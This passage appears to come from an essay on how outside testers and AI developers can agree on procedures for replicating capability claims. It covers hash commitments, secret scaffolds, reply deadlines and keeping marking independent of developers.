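Agreeing on a procedure is harder when the developer wants to keep its scaffold secret, or when the tester wants to keep its tasks private until the test so that the developer can't train on them. The two sides can still commit to a plan by publishing its hash before the test and the plan itself afterwards. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file, so anyone can check that the plan matches. A match shows only that the plan existed before the test. A developer could prepare ten plans and reveal the one that worked, so all hashes need to go in a public list where people can count them. Hashes also don't help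 if the scaffold stays secret. The tester may be able to run it under a confidentiality agreement, but other outsiders then have to trust the tester.

A developer that dislikes outside testing could also negotiate the wording for months, until nobody needs the result. The simplest remedy is for developers to publish the complete recipe with the claim, so that a tester who follows it exactly is using a procedure the developer has endorsed. Where the recipe has gaps, the tester can propose a way to fill them and set a deadline of, say, two weeks. If the developer doesn't reply by then, the tester goes ahead with the registered plan and notes the lack of reply in the report. Evidence of a dangerous capability shouldn't wait for an agreement, because one genuine success is enough to show that the model has it.

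The most serious worry is that developers will gain too much influence over tests of their own products. They have a strong incentive to ask for generous budgets, easy tasks and lenient marking. In the software-engineering review that Destefanis and colleagues cite, the odds of a reported confirmation were much higher when the original researchers took part, and leniency may partly explain this.

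Developers should have a say in the conditions for testing their claim, but not in the verdict. If a developer insists on its own scaffold and ten million tokens per task, the tester can agree, and the report then covers the claim only for that scaffold and budget. Each added condition narrows the claim, and readers can see this if the tester publishes the original announcement next to the agreed version. The tester should keep control of the marking, the logs and the decision to publish. A tester who thinks the agreed conditions are too favourable can also register a second test under ordinary conditions and report both results.
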